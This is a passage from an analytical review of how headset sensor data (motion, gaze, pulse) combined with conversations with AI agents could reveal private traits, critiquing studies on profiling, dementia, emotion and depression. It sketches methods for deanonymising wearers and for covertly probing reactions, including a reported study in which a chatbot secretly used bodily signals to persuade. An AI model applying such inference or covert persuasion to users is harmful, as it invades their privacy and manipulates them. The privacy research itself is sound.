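| Ethnicity (13 Asian, 7 other) | 79 | 51–73 | 78–86 | 61–80 | 42–69 |
| Physically fit (9 yes, 9 no) | 67 | 65–86 | 45–65 | 63–82 | 38–67 |
| Fear of heights (9 yes, 10 no) | 69 | 59–81 | 55–73 | 65–85 | 37–62 |

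Body motion scores 81 to 90 for stress, which hardly improves on a program that labels everyone "stressed". That program gets 13 people right and 4 wrong, and scores 26/30, or 87. Both would count as a high risk under the researchers' threshold of 80, which would make stress one of the most exposed traits.

The paper does not specify which version of F1 it uses, and some researchers calculate F1 separately for "yes" and "no" and average the two. Under averaging, the program that always outputs "stressed" would score only 43, and 81 to 90 would be impressive. Most of the gaze scores are around 50, roughly what guessing would score under averaging, which hints that the paper used this version.

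### What 20 people can show

Even if the results are read generously, 20 people are too few to support precise claims about 29 traits. Only four participants said they had felt no stress, so at least one of the five test groups contained none of them. Scoring every second separately yields thousands of results per app, but seconds from the same person resemble each other, so the experiment still has only 20 independent cases. If a model misclassifies one person throughout, its accuracy drops by five percentage points. A model that classifies 18 of 20 people correctly could plausibly do the same for anywhere from 70% to 97% of similar people.

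Four sensor groups, seven kinds of app and 29 traits make 812 scores, before any sensors are combined. With that many scores, some would look good by chance even if the sensors revealed nothing.

After the study, participants reported whether they had felt stressed during it, so each person's whole recording has a single stress label, even the parts when they were calm. The model may therefore have learned how certain people move rather than how to detect stress. Since everyone used the same headset, the study also cannot show whether a model trained on one device works on another.

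The results for height and gender are easier to believe, because they follow from what the sensors measure. Models that used body motion to infer height to within 5 cm scored 100 in the rhythm game, 90 in the shooting and archery apps, and 44 in the flight simulators, where players sit. Gender scores also fell, from 94 in the rhythm game to 65 in the flight simulators, because the models relied heavily on maximum standing height and did worse where posture hid it. Height was also among the most useful inputs for inferring physical fitness in several apps, so in a group of 20, a model that appears to detect fitness may mostly be detecting height.

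A larger study supports the general claim that movement reveals traits. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their background, health and habits, and obtained recordings of them playing on their own headsets. They turned 50 traits into yes-or-no questions and could reliably infer more than 40 of the answers from head and hand motion. However, all the recordings came from one game. For traits measured on a scale, such as height, the researchers also usually left out people in the middle, which makes the remaining groups easier to tell apart.

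### What a second sensor adds

Jarin and colleagues also trained models on several sensor groups at once. Adding facial expression to body motion raised the models' scores for inferring fear of heights, motion sickness and some interests and behaviours by 8 to 30%. Adding gaze as well raised scores by a further 2 to 5% in some kinds of app. The researchers conclude that combining sensors increases the risk of profiling.

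The full set of scores supports a weaker conclusion. Averaged over all 29 traits and seven kinds of app, the score rises by about 5 points when facial expression joins body motion. But sometimes facial expression alone was already better than body motion. Compared with whichever of the two did better, the average gain is only about 1 point. (This comparison is slightly hard on the combination, because it picks the better sensor after seeing the scores.)

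Individual scores changed a lot in both directions, which the average doesn't show. In social apps, body motion and facial expression each scored 45 for motion sickness, and together they scored 75. The combination seems to reveal a trait that neither reveals alone, although hand joints alone scored 78. In shooting apps, adding facial expression lowered the score for weight from 80 to 40. Extra sensor data can make a model worse because a model that receives 485 numbers per second from only 16 people can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns.

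The small gain from gaze is also uncertain because the physical fitness scores in the three-sensor results are identical to those for gaze alone, apparently by mistake.

Extra sensors probably add little when they measure the same thing. For example, the headset's height already shows how tall the wearer is, so a second estimate changes few predictions. Face length needs evidence that only one sensor provides, and other traits may too. More sensors also help an attacker because one can replace another that the wearer has blocked, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure.

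### Why gaze did badly, and when it does better

Jarin and colleagues summarize the gaze results as 49 to 60, though individual scores run from 16 to 71. The low scores are largely because the models received only the direction and position of each eye, reduced to five statistics per second. They did not receive pupil size, the order of eye movements within each second or what the person was looking at. The scores are therefore weak evidence that eye tracking is the least worrying sensor in a headset.

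Suppose two people look along the same kitchen shelf, and one pauses at the low-salt soup while the other pauses at the beer next to it. Their gaze data are nearly identical because their eyes point in almost the same direction. If an app also has data on what is on the shelf, it can distinguish them immediately and record who was interested in beer without machine learning.

Knowing what the wearer was looking at also helps in inferring mental effort and health. Pupils widen when people think hard, but they also widen in dim light, so a model needs data on the scene's brightness to estimate effort. A neurologist who asks a patient to follow a moving finger can see the eyes lag behind or jump ahead, but the same movements would mean little to someone who could not see the finger. Ibragimov and colleagues found that researchers have used eye movement for every kind of inference covered in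 their review, including health, mental states and preferences.

Some studies have had success predicting personality from gaze during a known activity. *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (2026) describes one that tracked people's eyes as they browsed their Facebook feeds. Twenty seconds of data were enough for acceptable predictions of extraversion and conscientiousness, though other traits were harder to predict. In another, 21 people viewed images and videos, and a classifier predicted their personality with encouraging accuracy. A shared task helps even if the model has no data on what each person looked at, because when people respond to similar things, differences in their eye movements are more likely to reflect differences between them. Participants in VR ProfiLens used the same apps but could explore them freely.

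These studies do not show that gaze reveals personality reliably, and the one with 21 people is as small as VR ProfiLens. But they do show why the weak gaze result in VR ProfiLens is not a good reason to feel reassured. In virtual reality, the app draws the scene, so it knows what is in it. On a mixed reality headset, a camera may supply the same information, and so can an agent that discusses the soup with the wearer.

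Gaze data may also help to identify a person without revealing much about them. *BehaVR* (2023), which supplied much of VR ProfiLens's sensor data, tested gaze as one way to tell its 20 participants apart. The gaze data included the distance between the eyes, which varies from person to person and hardly changes over time but doesn't indicate whether someone is organized. Identification is also easier in one respect, because the model was trained on recordings of everyone it must recognize.

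### Location and heart signals

Location data takes very little inference to interpret. The place where a pair of glasses spends most nights is probably the wearer's home, and the place where it spends most weekdays is probably their workplace. Suppose the wearer lives in a building with 99 other people and works in an office with 1,000 of the city's million residents. If homes and workplaces are unrelated, the expected number of neighbours who also work there is 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1. The two places together are therefore usually enough to identify the wearer, and anyone with a list of residents and a staff directory can find the name. Regular visits to a clinic or a place of worship reveal more sensitive information.

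VR ProfiLens could not test any of this because its participants were all in the same location. Virtual reality headsets are a poor source of such data anyway, since people mostly use them in one or two rooms. Glasses worn all day, or the phone connected to them, are a much better source.

Heart signals are harder to obtain from current consumer headsets, which generally have no dedicated heart sensor. But each heartbeat moves the head very slightly by pushing blood into it, and a headset's motion sensors can detect small vibrations. Ibragimov and colleagues report that researchers have tried to infer heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure from motion data. Jarin and colleagues cite a 2023 study, *Facereader*, that obtained vital signs from the motion sensors of augmented and virtual reality headsets. Walking shakes a headset far more than a heartbeat does, so this probably works best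 when the wearer sits still.

If blood pressure readings of this kind became accurate, a headset could detect the wearer's condition before they mentioned it to the agent. A fast pulse is more ambiguous because it may come from climbing stairs, drinking coffee or feeling afraid, and motion data would help identify only the climbing.

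## How can words and sensor data reveal more together?

If a wearer with a fast pulse tells the agent, "That was my third espresso", the agent learns why the pulse is fast, which the heart signal alone doesn't show. Words and sensor data can complement each other in at least six ways. Engineers have built working versions of some, usually to make an agent more helpful. Others depend on a series of inferences that researchers have tested separately but not together.

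### Putting a name to a way of moving

Suppose a wearer uses a nickname in a virtual world and, during a break, dictates an email and asks the agent to sign it "Ruth Adeyemi." The app can now store that name with several minutes of head and hand movement from the same session. If someone with the same movements later uses an account with another nickname, anyone who has that record can link the name to that account too.

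Researchers have shown that movements can be matched in this way, and Ibragimov and colleagues list linking seemingly anonymous accounts as a known risk. They add that the attacker need not run the app, because another person in the same virtual room can film an avatar and estimate its joint positions from the video. The wearer may not have to say a name, since Lermen and colleagues identified some people from partly redacted conversations.

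All the steps needed to link a remark in one app to an anonymous account in another have so far been inferred, not demonstrated together. The weakest step is the change of app, which made people much harder to recognize in tests by Schach and colleagues.

### What a glance refers to

In *GazePointAR*, Lee, Chu and colleagues (2024) built a voice assistant for augmented reality that can answer "What is this?" In their example, the wearer looks at a snack while asking. The software uses gaze, pointing gestures and image recognition to replace "this" with "packaged item with text that says orion pocachip original", then sends the completed question to a language model.

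This demonstrated method uses a glance to clarify what the wearer says. The question sent to the language model then includes, in words, what the wearer was looking at. If the provider logs that question, deleting the gaze recording will not remove the information.

What a wearer says can also clarify what a glance means. If their eyes rest on a row of beer bottles for three seconds just after they say, "My sister's coming, what does she drink?", the look indicates little about their own habits. If they have just said, "I'm four weeks sober", it may indicate a great deal. Nobody has tested this inference, but gaze researchers find that context changes what eye movements mean. *GazeMind* (2026), a system for estimating mental effort that Meta's research laboratory developed with two partners, therefore gives a language model a different set of rules for each task. Short pauses of the eyes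 suggest low effort during reading, because the reader is skimming easy text, but high effort during a game, because the player is tracking several moving targets. A wearer who says "I'm doing my tax return" has already identified the task.

### An assistant that interprets gaze and speech

*From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that already does much of this. It tracks how someone reads a text and then discusses the text with them aloud. The reader wears Aria glasses, whose outward camera films the page while software marks the point of gaze with a red dot. Every half second, the language model GPT-4.1 receives the image and an enlarged view of the area around the dot. It returns the word or object there with some context, such as the sentence that contains the word.

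After the person finishes reading, the model searches this time-stamped list for signs of difficulty, such as looking repeatedly at the same sentence, returning to earlier ones, skipping passages or staring away from the page. A voice model then receives the text and the analysis and uses them to guide a spoken conversation.

The researchers tested the assistant on 36 people, each of whom read one passage with gaze tracking and another without. Without tracking, the assistant had to guess from the text alone what a reader would find hard.

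| Average result | Text only | Text and gaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts recalled | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Definitions answered correctly | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Questions about concepts answered correctly | 49.1% | 51.9% |
| Rated accuracy of the analysis (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.50 |
| Rated personalization of the analysis (1–7) | 3.94 | 5.50 |
| Words the reader spoke to the assistant | 83 | 57 |

The gains on definitions and concepts are small enough to be due to chance. The gain in recall is statistically significant but modest. Each reader had to recall three facts, so the gain amounts to one extra fact for every four or five readers.

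Readers rated the gaze-based analysis as clearly more accurate, but this may partly reflect its detail, since it listed particular words and the seconds at which the reader had returned to them. One participant had wondered whether the assistant was listing things at random, but trusted it because it was more specific. In a later side-by-side comparison, 23 of the 36 readers preferred the gaze-based analysis. If readers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

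Five participants also described cases in which the assistant mistook rereading or skimming for a sign of difficulty. One had reread certain passages even though "those were the parts I understood the best", and another had skimmed because the topic was familiar. The researchers had expected such mistakes and had told the assistant to hedge its guesses and check them with the reader.

The most interesting result for privacy may be that readers spoke about 30% fewer words, because they did not have to explain what had confused them. Bozkir and colleagues expected people to reveal more because they would talk more, but here the assistant had more information about the readers even though they talked less. The experiment shows that one system can combine first-person video, gaze and speech to infer a mental state that the reader has not mentioned. However, it measured how well the assistant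 helped, and confusion about a passage on inflation is not very sensitive information. In a related study, *GazeSummary*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that language models can use a reader's gaze to write personalized summaries.

### When the body qualifies the words

An agent asks how the new job is going. The wearer's pulse jumps, and after a long pause they say "Fine." A transcript of the answer contains only that word. A friend in the room would probably notice the pause and wonder whether the job is really going well.

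Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026), in *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, divide mismatches between speech and body language into three types. The body can strengthen what the words express, soften it, or leak a feeling that the words conceal. They tested this with virtual speakers, including a woman who says "I am happy for you" while her body communicates something else, and observers perceived the intended changes in attitude and emotion. So people can recognize a mismatch designed to be seen. Detecting a real one from a headset wearer's pulse, gaze and head motion is far harder. Experiments on clinical interviews and on emotion recognition come closer to measuring what such signals add to words.

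Misreading sensor data could be worse than having none. Someone who trusts the data over the wearer's words may disbelieve a truthful answer because the wearer's heart was still beating fast from climbing the stairs.

### Remarks that train a model

When a wearer tells the agent, "I've got a migraine coming on," the remark reveals something about the wearer's health and also labels the preceding minutes of gaze and head motion as an example of an approaching migraine. With enough labelled examples, a company could train a model to detect migraines in wearers who never mention them.

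The attacker that Jarin and colleagues imagine needs labels before profiling anyone. Labels are otherwise hard to get, but conversation could supply many of them. Suppose a million people use an agent each day and one in 10,000 mentions a migraine. That would produce 100 labelled recordings a day, compared with 20 participants in all of VR ProfiLens. A company could also use the same recordings to detect many different traits. Ibragimov and colleagues note that a model trained to recognize people can often be retrained to predict gender, for example, by replacing the names in the training data with genders.

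Volunteers have supplied labels of this kind on purpose. In *MyMove* (Kim, Lazar and colleagues, 2022), older adults described their activities aloud to a smartwatch, including how long each lasted and how much effort it took. For *GazeMind*, 152 people rated their mental effort as low, moderate or high every 15 to 30 seconds, which produced over 10,000 labels for about 40 hours of recordings. GazeMind finds recordings that resemble a new one and adds them, with their labels, to a language model's prompt, so it can use new labels without retraining the model.

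Casual remarks would be messier, since people exaggerate, joke and talk about other people's symptoms. It is an open question whether they would make good enough labels, but an agent can improve them by asking questions. When the reading assistant asks whether a term was unclear, the answer both corrects its guess and labels the reader's eye movements.

### Asking a question and recording the reaction

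Background sensors record a revealing reaction only if something happens to cause one, but an agent can prompt a reaction by asking a question and noting when the wearer hears it. It might first ask a few dull questions to find out how much the wearer's pupils and pulse usually vary, then ask about debts and compare the readings. It can also ask about debts again later, in different words, and average the results. If the random errors in single readings are unrelated, the average of 16 readings has a quarter of the error of one, although people may react less as they get used to a topic.

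In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset with a built-in heart sensor and argue aloud with a chatbot about four of their own opinions each. In half of the conversations, the language model received sensor data with each of the person's replies. The data showed how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since the chatbot's last message appeared, along with the resting averages for both. In those conversations, the model also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its arguments without mentioning the signals.

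Participants did not know that the chatbot could receive their bodily signals. They rated it 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. The experiment shows that a headset can tie a bodily reaction to a particular message and pass it to a language model during the conversation, but not that the model understood the reaction. In a preliminary test, judges detected adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the signals and instructions to use them, 15.1% with only the instructions and 2.8% with only the signals. The replies clearly changed, but nobody checked whether they fitted what the person felt. The main experiment removed the instructions along with the signals, so the difference in ratings can't be attributed to the signals alone.

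Combining words and sensor data to extract a particular fact is still theoretical. *Distinctive pupil and microsaccade-rate signatures in self-recognition* (2023) reports that people's pupils and tiny involuntary eye movements respond distinctively when they recognize their own face. It suggests uses related to tests for concealed knowledge, which do not rely on what a suspect says. An agent could in principle show the wearer a photograph, ask "Do you know her?" and compare a spoken "No" with the response of the wearer's eyes. However, eye trackers that take 30 readings a second would probably miss the tiny movements.

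### Estimating data that the wearer withheld

If a wearer refuses an app access to eye tracking, or their glasses have no eye tracker, the app can still estimate gaze from other data. *EgoGazeLite* (Stoiber and Lassen, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict gaze from first-person video. One part of the network finds what stands out in the scene, including anything that has changed since the previous frame. Another uses the features of whatever the wearer was recently looking at to predict where their attention will go next. The network merges the two predictions into a single point.

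On average, the predicted direction was 8.33 degrees away from the one measured by an eye tracker. The error was 7.58 degrees for cooking and 10.23 degrees for playing music. On a shelf 60 cm away, 7.58 degrees is about 8 cm, roughly the width of a tin. The prediction would therefore often show which part of the shelf the wearer was looking at, but could easily point to the wrong tin.

The predicted gaze was accurate enough for the researchers' purpose, which was to send language models only the important part of each frame. They cropped 138 video clips around the predicted gaze and, separately, around the measured gaze, then had two versions of Google's Gemini describe the activity. Scoring each version's descriptions with five methods gave ten comparisons between predicted and measured gaze, and none showed a significant difference. The scores were equivalent to within half a standard deviation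 in all ten comparisons, but to within a fifth in only four. Crops around the centre of the frame generally did worse. The crops were wide enough to absorb an error of several degrees, so the result does not show that predicted gaze is as good as measured gaze for inferring private traits, which Stoiber and Lassen did not test.

A gaze estimate computed only from video cannot contain any information about the wearer that isn't in the video. It makes the video easier to exploit, but it will miss a furtive glance that leaves no trace there.

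Other data can also replace gaze data. *HOIGaze* (2025) estimates gaze from head and hand movements while people handle objects, because someone who reaches for a tin usually looks towards it. Ni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When VR Meets BCI*, report over 96% accuracy in tracking gaze movements from a headset's motion sensors alone, which apps can usually read without asking permission. Their illustration distinguishes looks up, down, left and right, which is much less precise than identifying which tin someone is looking at.

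Someone who blocks a headset's microphone may still reveal part of a conversation through its motion sensors. *Beyond the Voice* (2025) describes an earlier system, Face-Mic, that used these sensors to pick up the small facial movements of speech. In tests with 45 people and four commercial headsets, Face-Mic identified speakers and their gender with high accuracy and had some success in reconstructing what they said.

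### How much the sensor data adds

A formula from information theory shows when combining the two sources matters. Let S be the secret, C the conversation (including what the agent says) and X the sensor data. I(S; C) is the average number of bits by which knowing the conversation reduces uncertainty about the secret. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Then

I(S; C, X) = I(S; C) + I(S; X | C)

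The left side is how much the conversation and the sensor data reveal together. On the right, I(S; C) is how much the conversation reveals alone, and I(S; X | C) is how much the sensor data adds for someone who already has the conversation. The formula always holds, so the practical question is how large I(S; X | C) is.

Sensor data that is revealing by itself may still add nothing to what the wearer has said, as when the wearer has already told the agent the truth about their blood pressure. Something similar may have happened in the reading experiment by Danry and colleagues. For the hardest passages, readers no longer rated the gaze-based analysis as more accurate, perhaps because the text alone showed what anyone would struggle with.

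Data from two sensors can overlap in the same way. *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) tested whether a model could identify 38 people from their movements as they explored virtual scenes. The model was right 62.5% of the time with eye movements, 60% with head position and 62.5% with both. Adding hand position raised this to 75%. The results varied so much between test groups that a modest gain from combining eye and head data could have gone unnoticed. The study also did not try methods designed to combine different kinds of data, so the eye and head data may have contained complementary information that the model failed to use.

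The added term can also be larger than what the sensor data reveals alone. Suppose that half of all wearers want low-salt soup, and that the low-salt tin is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the ordinary one. The agent says which side the low-salt tin is on, and the wearer looks at the tin they want. The transcript shows where the low-salt tin is but not whether the wearer wants it. The gaze log shows only a look to the left or right. Each record alone reveals zero bits about what the wearer wants, but together they reveal the full one bit. Such a combination would be a "novel" invasion in the stronger of the two senses the 2024 hypothesis left open.

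The formula describes an ideal analyst, for whom extra data never makes the average prediction worse. Real models can do worse with more data, as some did in VR ProfiLens.

### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are invented for illustration. Suppose 5% of wearers have a condition that requires a low-salt diet, so the initial odds that a wearer has it are 1 to 19. People with the condition are four times as likely as others to ask the agent for low-salt recipes, and three times as likely to check labels for salt content.

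| What the analyst has | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither cue | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The spoken request | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| The look at the label | 3 to 19 | about 14% |
| Both, if independent | 12 to 19 | about 39% |
| Both, if the look adds only a factor of 1.2 | 4.8 to 19 | about 20% |

The 39% figure assumes that the two cues are independent, both among people with the condition and among people without it. That is doubtful here, because anyone who asks for low-salt recipes, for whatever reason, will probably check the salt content of a tin. Once the analyst has the request, the look adds little information. If it multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 3, the probability rises from about 17% to only 20%. Simply multiplying the strength of every cue would make the analyst far too confident. Even at 39%, most of the people the analyst flagged would not have the condition,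 though that accuracy might be enough for an advertiser.

Combining cues can have a much larger effect on identification. In a city of a million people, suppose the wearer mentions that they tune pianos for a living, as does one resident in 10,000. That leaves 100 candidates. The headset also reveals an unusual combination of height and arm length that one resident in 1,000 has, which alone would leave 1,000 candidates. If piano tuners are built like everyone else, the expected number of other residents who match both cues by chance is

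1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.1

so the wearer is probably the only match. If the wearer had instead mentioned playing professional basketball, and the headset had shown that they were very tall, the cues would overlap. Perhaps half of the 100 players would be that tall, which would still leave 50 candidates.

To turn a unique match into a name, an attacker could use records that list both cues for named people, but few registers include arm length. A collection of movement recordings from named people would also work, and the conversation makes it easier to search. If the remark about pianos cuts a million candidates to 100, a movement classifier too inaccurate to identify one person in the whole city may be accurate enough to pick out the wearer.

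## How much more do the two reveal when measured?

No published study appears to have measured how much more someone can infer about headset wearers by combining sensor data with their free conversation with an AI agent. Such a study would record people talking to the agent, then predict a trait they had not stated, using their words alone, the sensor data alone and both together. Bozkir and colleagues called for measurements in 2024. Since then, *From Gaze to Data* (Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues, 2025) has discussed the privacy risks of giving gaze data to generative AI, and *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (2025) has examined what people think of such agents in extended reality.

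No headset experiment so far has measured what sensor data and a wearer's disclosures to an AI agent reveal together. Jarin and colleagues and Aziz and Komogortsev combined sensors with one another but not with speech. Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot the bodily signals of people who were arguing with it, but they measured persuasion rather than inference. Son and Rubo (2026), in *Automated Inference of Social Anxiety From Behavior in Social Virtual Reality*, may have come closest. They had 128 university students hold 30-minute conversations through avatars, and examined whether known signs of social anxiety, such as avoiding the other person's eyes and speaking quietly, also appear in virtual reality. However, the students talked to a person rather than an agent, and how quietly they spoke doesn't measure what they disclosed.

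Researchers studying dementia, emotion and depression have compared what words and body signals reveal separately and together. Researchers have also tested what gaze adds to first-person video. Most of these experiments recorded people in front of an ordinary screen. None tested whether people could be identified, so the example of the piano tuner with unusually long arms still rests only on a calculation.

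### Dementia

Alzheimer's disease affects both speech and eye movements. Patients tend to convey less information when they describe a picture, and they reread words more often. A group at the University of British Columbia has used these effects in two experiments on screening for memory problems.

In the first study (Barral and colleagues, 2020), 68 memory patients and 73 healthy people described a picture while a desktop eye tracker recorded their gaze. Language alone gave an AUC of 0.73, eye movements alone 0.77 and both together 0.80 (guessing would give 0.5).

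*Classification of Alzheimer’s Disease Leveraging Multi-task Machine Learning Analysis* (Jang, Soroski and colleagues, 2021) describes the second experiment, in which 79 patients and 83 healthy people did four tasks. They stared at a cross for ten seconds, described a picture of a kitchen, read a paragraph aloud and talked about a happy memory. The researchers trained separate models on language and eye movements and averaged their predictions. Averaging over all four tasks gave an AUC of 0.83.

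That figure doesn't show what eye movements add to language, because using more tasks also adds more speech. The results for single tasks are more useful. The researchers tried three types of model on the picture task and three on the reading task, and language did better than eye movements in all six comparisons. Adding eye movements to language changed the AUC by −0.01 to +0.04, with an average gain of 0.02.

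A gain that small could be due to chance. With 162 people, an AUC of 0.80 is uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction. The difference between two models is less uncertain when both are tested on the same people, but 0.02 is still very small. The paper gives much narrower margins, mostly 0.01 to 0.03, but these seem to describe how much the scores varied across repeated tests on the same participants.

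The true gain could also be larger. The researchers had no usable eye data for 36 people, so the combined model relied on language for them. The language data also included 172 measurements of how the voice sounded, which were generally more useful than the wording, so eye movements might add more for an analyst who has only a transcript. But the patients were on average six years older than the healthy group, so any of the models may have partly detected age.

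Gaze and speech also gave some of the same information. In the picture task, the most useful feature of people's wording was whether they mentioned the view outside the kitchen window, and three of the five most useful features of their eye movements involved looking at the window or shifting their gaze to it. People probably look at what they describe, so the gaze data partly repeated what they said.

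Of the four tasks, talking about a happy memory was the most like a conversation, since people chose what to talk about. The eye data from that task was so weakly related to the diagnosis that the researchers left it out. They suspected that people with nothing to look at on the screen let their eyes wander or looked at the experimenter. Headset wearers usually have something to look at, but it may have nothing to do with what they are saying.

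The researchers averaged separate predictions, so they could not have detected a pattern that exists only in the combination of speech and gaze. The experiment therefore did not test for "novel" invasions in the stronger sense.

In *Predicting MCI Status From Multimodal Language Data Using Cascaded Classifiers*, Fraser, Lundholm Fors and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish 26 Swedish speakers with mild cognitive impairment from 29 healthy ones. When participants read aloud, their eye movements gave an AUC of up to 0.73 and their voices up to 0.64. Combining these with their answers to questions about the text gave 0.72, no better than eye movements alone. But combining data from three activities (reading aloud, reading silently and describing a picture) gave 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the best single source, eye movements during silent reading.

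Different activities may reveal different weaknesses, while voice and gaze from the same minute mostly reveal the same one. If that holds beyond these 55 people, a company that records its customers throughout the day would gain more from combining data than an app that records one short session. The gain also depends on how the data is combined. When the researchers put all the measurements into a single model, the AUC was only 0.79, worse than with eye movements alone.

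Moro‐Velazquez, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal characterization of Alzheimer's Disease using speech, eye movement, and handwriting*, tested 11 patients and 13 healthy people. Each of the three sources alone distinguished the groups with 75.3% to 77.4% accuracy, and all three together did so with 77.9% accuracy. The researchers conclude that combining the sources distinguishes the groups better. But with 24 people, classifying one more person correctly raises accuracy by about four percentage points, so a gain of half a point over the best single source is not evidence that combining them helps.

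Many other results come without scores for the separate sources. *Artificial Intelligence for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, lists a model that used sound and eye tracking to distinguish 21 Alzheimer's patients from 37 healthy people with 85.9% accuracy. *Artificial neural networks fighting real neural decline*, another review, lists one that detects early impairment from speech, language and video with an AUC of 0.853. Both scores are good, but they don't show how much combining the sources contributed.

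### Emotion

Emotion researchers have tested how much gaze data helps models predict emotion from the sound of speech, without using the words. The models continuously predict two numbers during a recording: arousal, which is how energetic the speaker is, and valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. The models are trained and tested against ratings from people who watched the recordings, so they predict how emotional the speaker appears, which may differ from what the speaker feels. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the raters, and 0 means none.

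In *Continuous Affect Prediction Using Eye Gaze and Speech*, O'Dwyer, Flynn and Murray (2017) used 150 recordings and estimated gaze from ordinary video with software. For arousal, speech alone scored 0.339, gaze alone 0.154 and the best combination 0.351. For valence, the scores were 0.230, 0.212 and 0.275. The paper reports the gains over speech alone as 3.5% and 19.5%, but the absolute gains are only 0.012 and 0.045.

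The researchers merged speech and gaze in four ways, and the figures above are for whichever did best. For arousal, the other three ways did worse than speech alone, so the small gain could easily be luck. For valence, all four did better than speech alone, which is better evidence that gaze helped. A related experiment in *Affective computing using speech and eye gaze* (2018) also found a larger improvement for valence (6.13%) than for arousal (1.62%).

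The pattern reversed in a later experiment. *Eye-based Continuous Affect Prediction* (O'Dwyer, Murray and Flynn, 2019) used recordings of 23 people who worked on a task together in French, and added pupil size and eyelid movements to gaze. The eye data raised the arousal score from 0.675 to 0.737 but lowered the valence score from 0.103 to 0.059. These figures come from only eight of the speakers, whom the researchers had also used to choose which eye measurements to keep. That choice should have favored the eye data, but the valence predictions still got worse.

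Someone who combined gaze and speech without checking whether gaze helps could therefore end up with a less accurate emotional profile. A company with plenty of labelled recordings could find out where gaze helps and ignore it elsewhere, but an outsider with little labelled data could not.

### Depression

The experiment in *A virtual reality-based multimodal framework for adolescent depression screening using machine learning* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) superficially resembles the missing study. In a virtual magical forest, 51 adolescents with depression and 64 without it talked to Xuyu, an animated character that used Anthropic's language model Claude and asked about their worries and hopes for the future. The researchers recorded their brain activity, eye movements and heart signals during the conversation. A model trained on these signals reached an AUC of 0.921 and classified 81.7%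 of the participants correctly. It identified 65% of the depressed adolescents (33 of 51) and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 64 others.

However, the researchers recorded the adolescents' spoken answers but gave the model only the signals from the brain, eyes and heart. They also didn't report separate scores for the three signals. The experiment therefore shows that body signals recorded around a conversation with an AI agent may reveal depression, but it doesn't show whether the conversation would have revealed more, or what the two would have revealed together.

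The high score also calls for some caution. The depressed group was two years older on average (16.3 against 14.1), and brain rhythms and heart signals change during adolescence. The researchers chose the measurements that differed most clearly between the groups, apparently using all 115 participants, including those on whom they tested the model. That tends to inflate accuracy. The equipment, a laboratory recorder and a medical eye-examination device, was also very different from a consumer headset, and the researchers mention computers but no headset in their description of the method. Only about three of the session's ten minutes were for the supportive conversation, and five were for relaxation.

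*Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system* (Takemoto, Aispuriete and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 people answered questions from an avatar on a screen. The researchers also recorded heart rate and eye movements, but analysed only the number of words spoken and the behaviour visible in the webcam video, including facial expressions and gaze direction. Both teams therefore collected most of the data needed for a direct comparison but used only part of it.

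Cenacchi, Richards and Cao (2025) compared the sources in *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders*, using 405 records of interviews about mental health. Their models assigned each person to one of five levels of depression. Accuracy was 86.2% from words alone, 82.8% from voice alone, and 41.3% from facial movement, gaze and head position together. Combining all three sources gave 85.2%, slightly less than words alone but well within the margin of error. Results for post-traumatic stress were similar, at 86.2% for words alone and 85.4% for all three combined.

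The body data was even weaker than 41.3% suggests. Of the 405 records, 187 belonged to the lowest level of depression, so a program that assigned that level to every record would be right 46.2% of the time. The body data may have done poorly partly because the researchers reduced each interview's face and gaze data to averages and measures of spread. If someone looked away whenever the interviewer mentioned their family, the averages would show only that they sometimes looked away. A headset's time-stamped record would show when they looked away, so each glance could be matched to what the interviewer had just said.

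Cenacchi and colleagues also report a benefit from combining the sources. When they estimated severity on a 24-point scale, the typical error fell from 2.22 points with words alone to 1.91 with all three sources. These severity results are hard to reconcile with their other results. They report an error of 3.12 points for the body data alone, but its AUC of 0.52 means that it barely did better than guessing. Judging by the number of people at each level, giving everyone the average score would produce an error of nearly 6 points, and a source that reveals almost nothing should do about as badly. The severity results therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

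A smaller experiment, *TRI-DEP* (Nurfidausi, Mancini and Torroni, 2025), found at best a modest gain from adding brain signals to speech. It used clinical interviews and brain recordings from 38 people in China. Its models for depression had an F1 of 0.784 from the words, 0.809 from the voice and 0.446 from the brain signals. Words and voice together scored 0.839, and adding brain signals raised this to 0.864. But when the researchers merged the predictions with a different formula, words and voice alone scored 0.863, only 0.001 less than the score with brain signals. The researchers recorded brain signals while participants were resting, so the signals could not show a reaction to any interview question.

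Other researchers report larger gains. Cenacchi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of post-traumatic stress detection in which models with several kinds of data averaged 96% accuracy, compared with 86% to 90% for models with one kind. *MF-GCN* (2025), a paper on detecting depression from eye tracking, faces and voices, also cites several studies in which combinations did better than single sources. The gap in the meta-analysis may be partly due to easier tasks or smaller samples in some studies. Researchers who have built a combined model are also more likely to publish if it does better than single-source models. Comparisons that test both kinds of model on the same people are more informative, and those in the experiments above mostly show small gains or none.

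### Intentions

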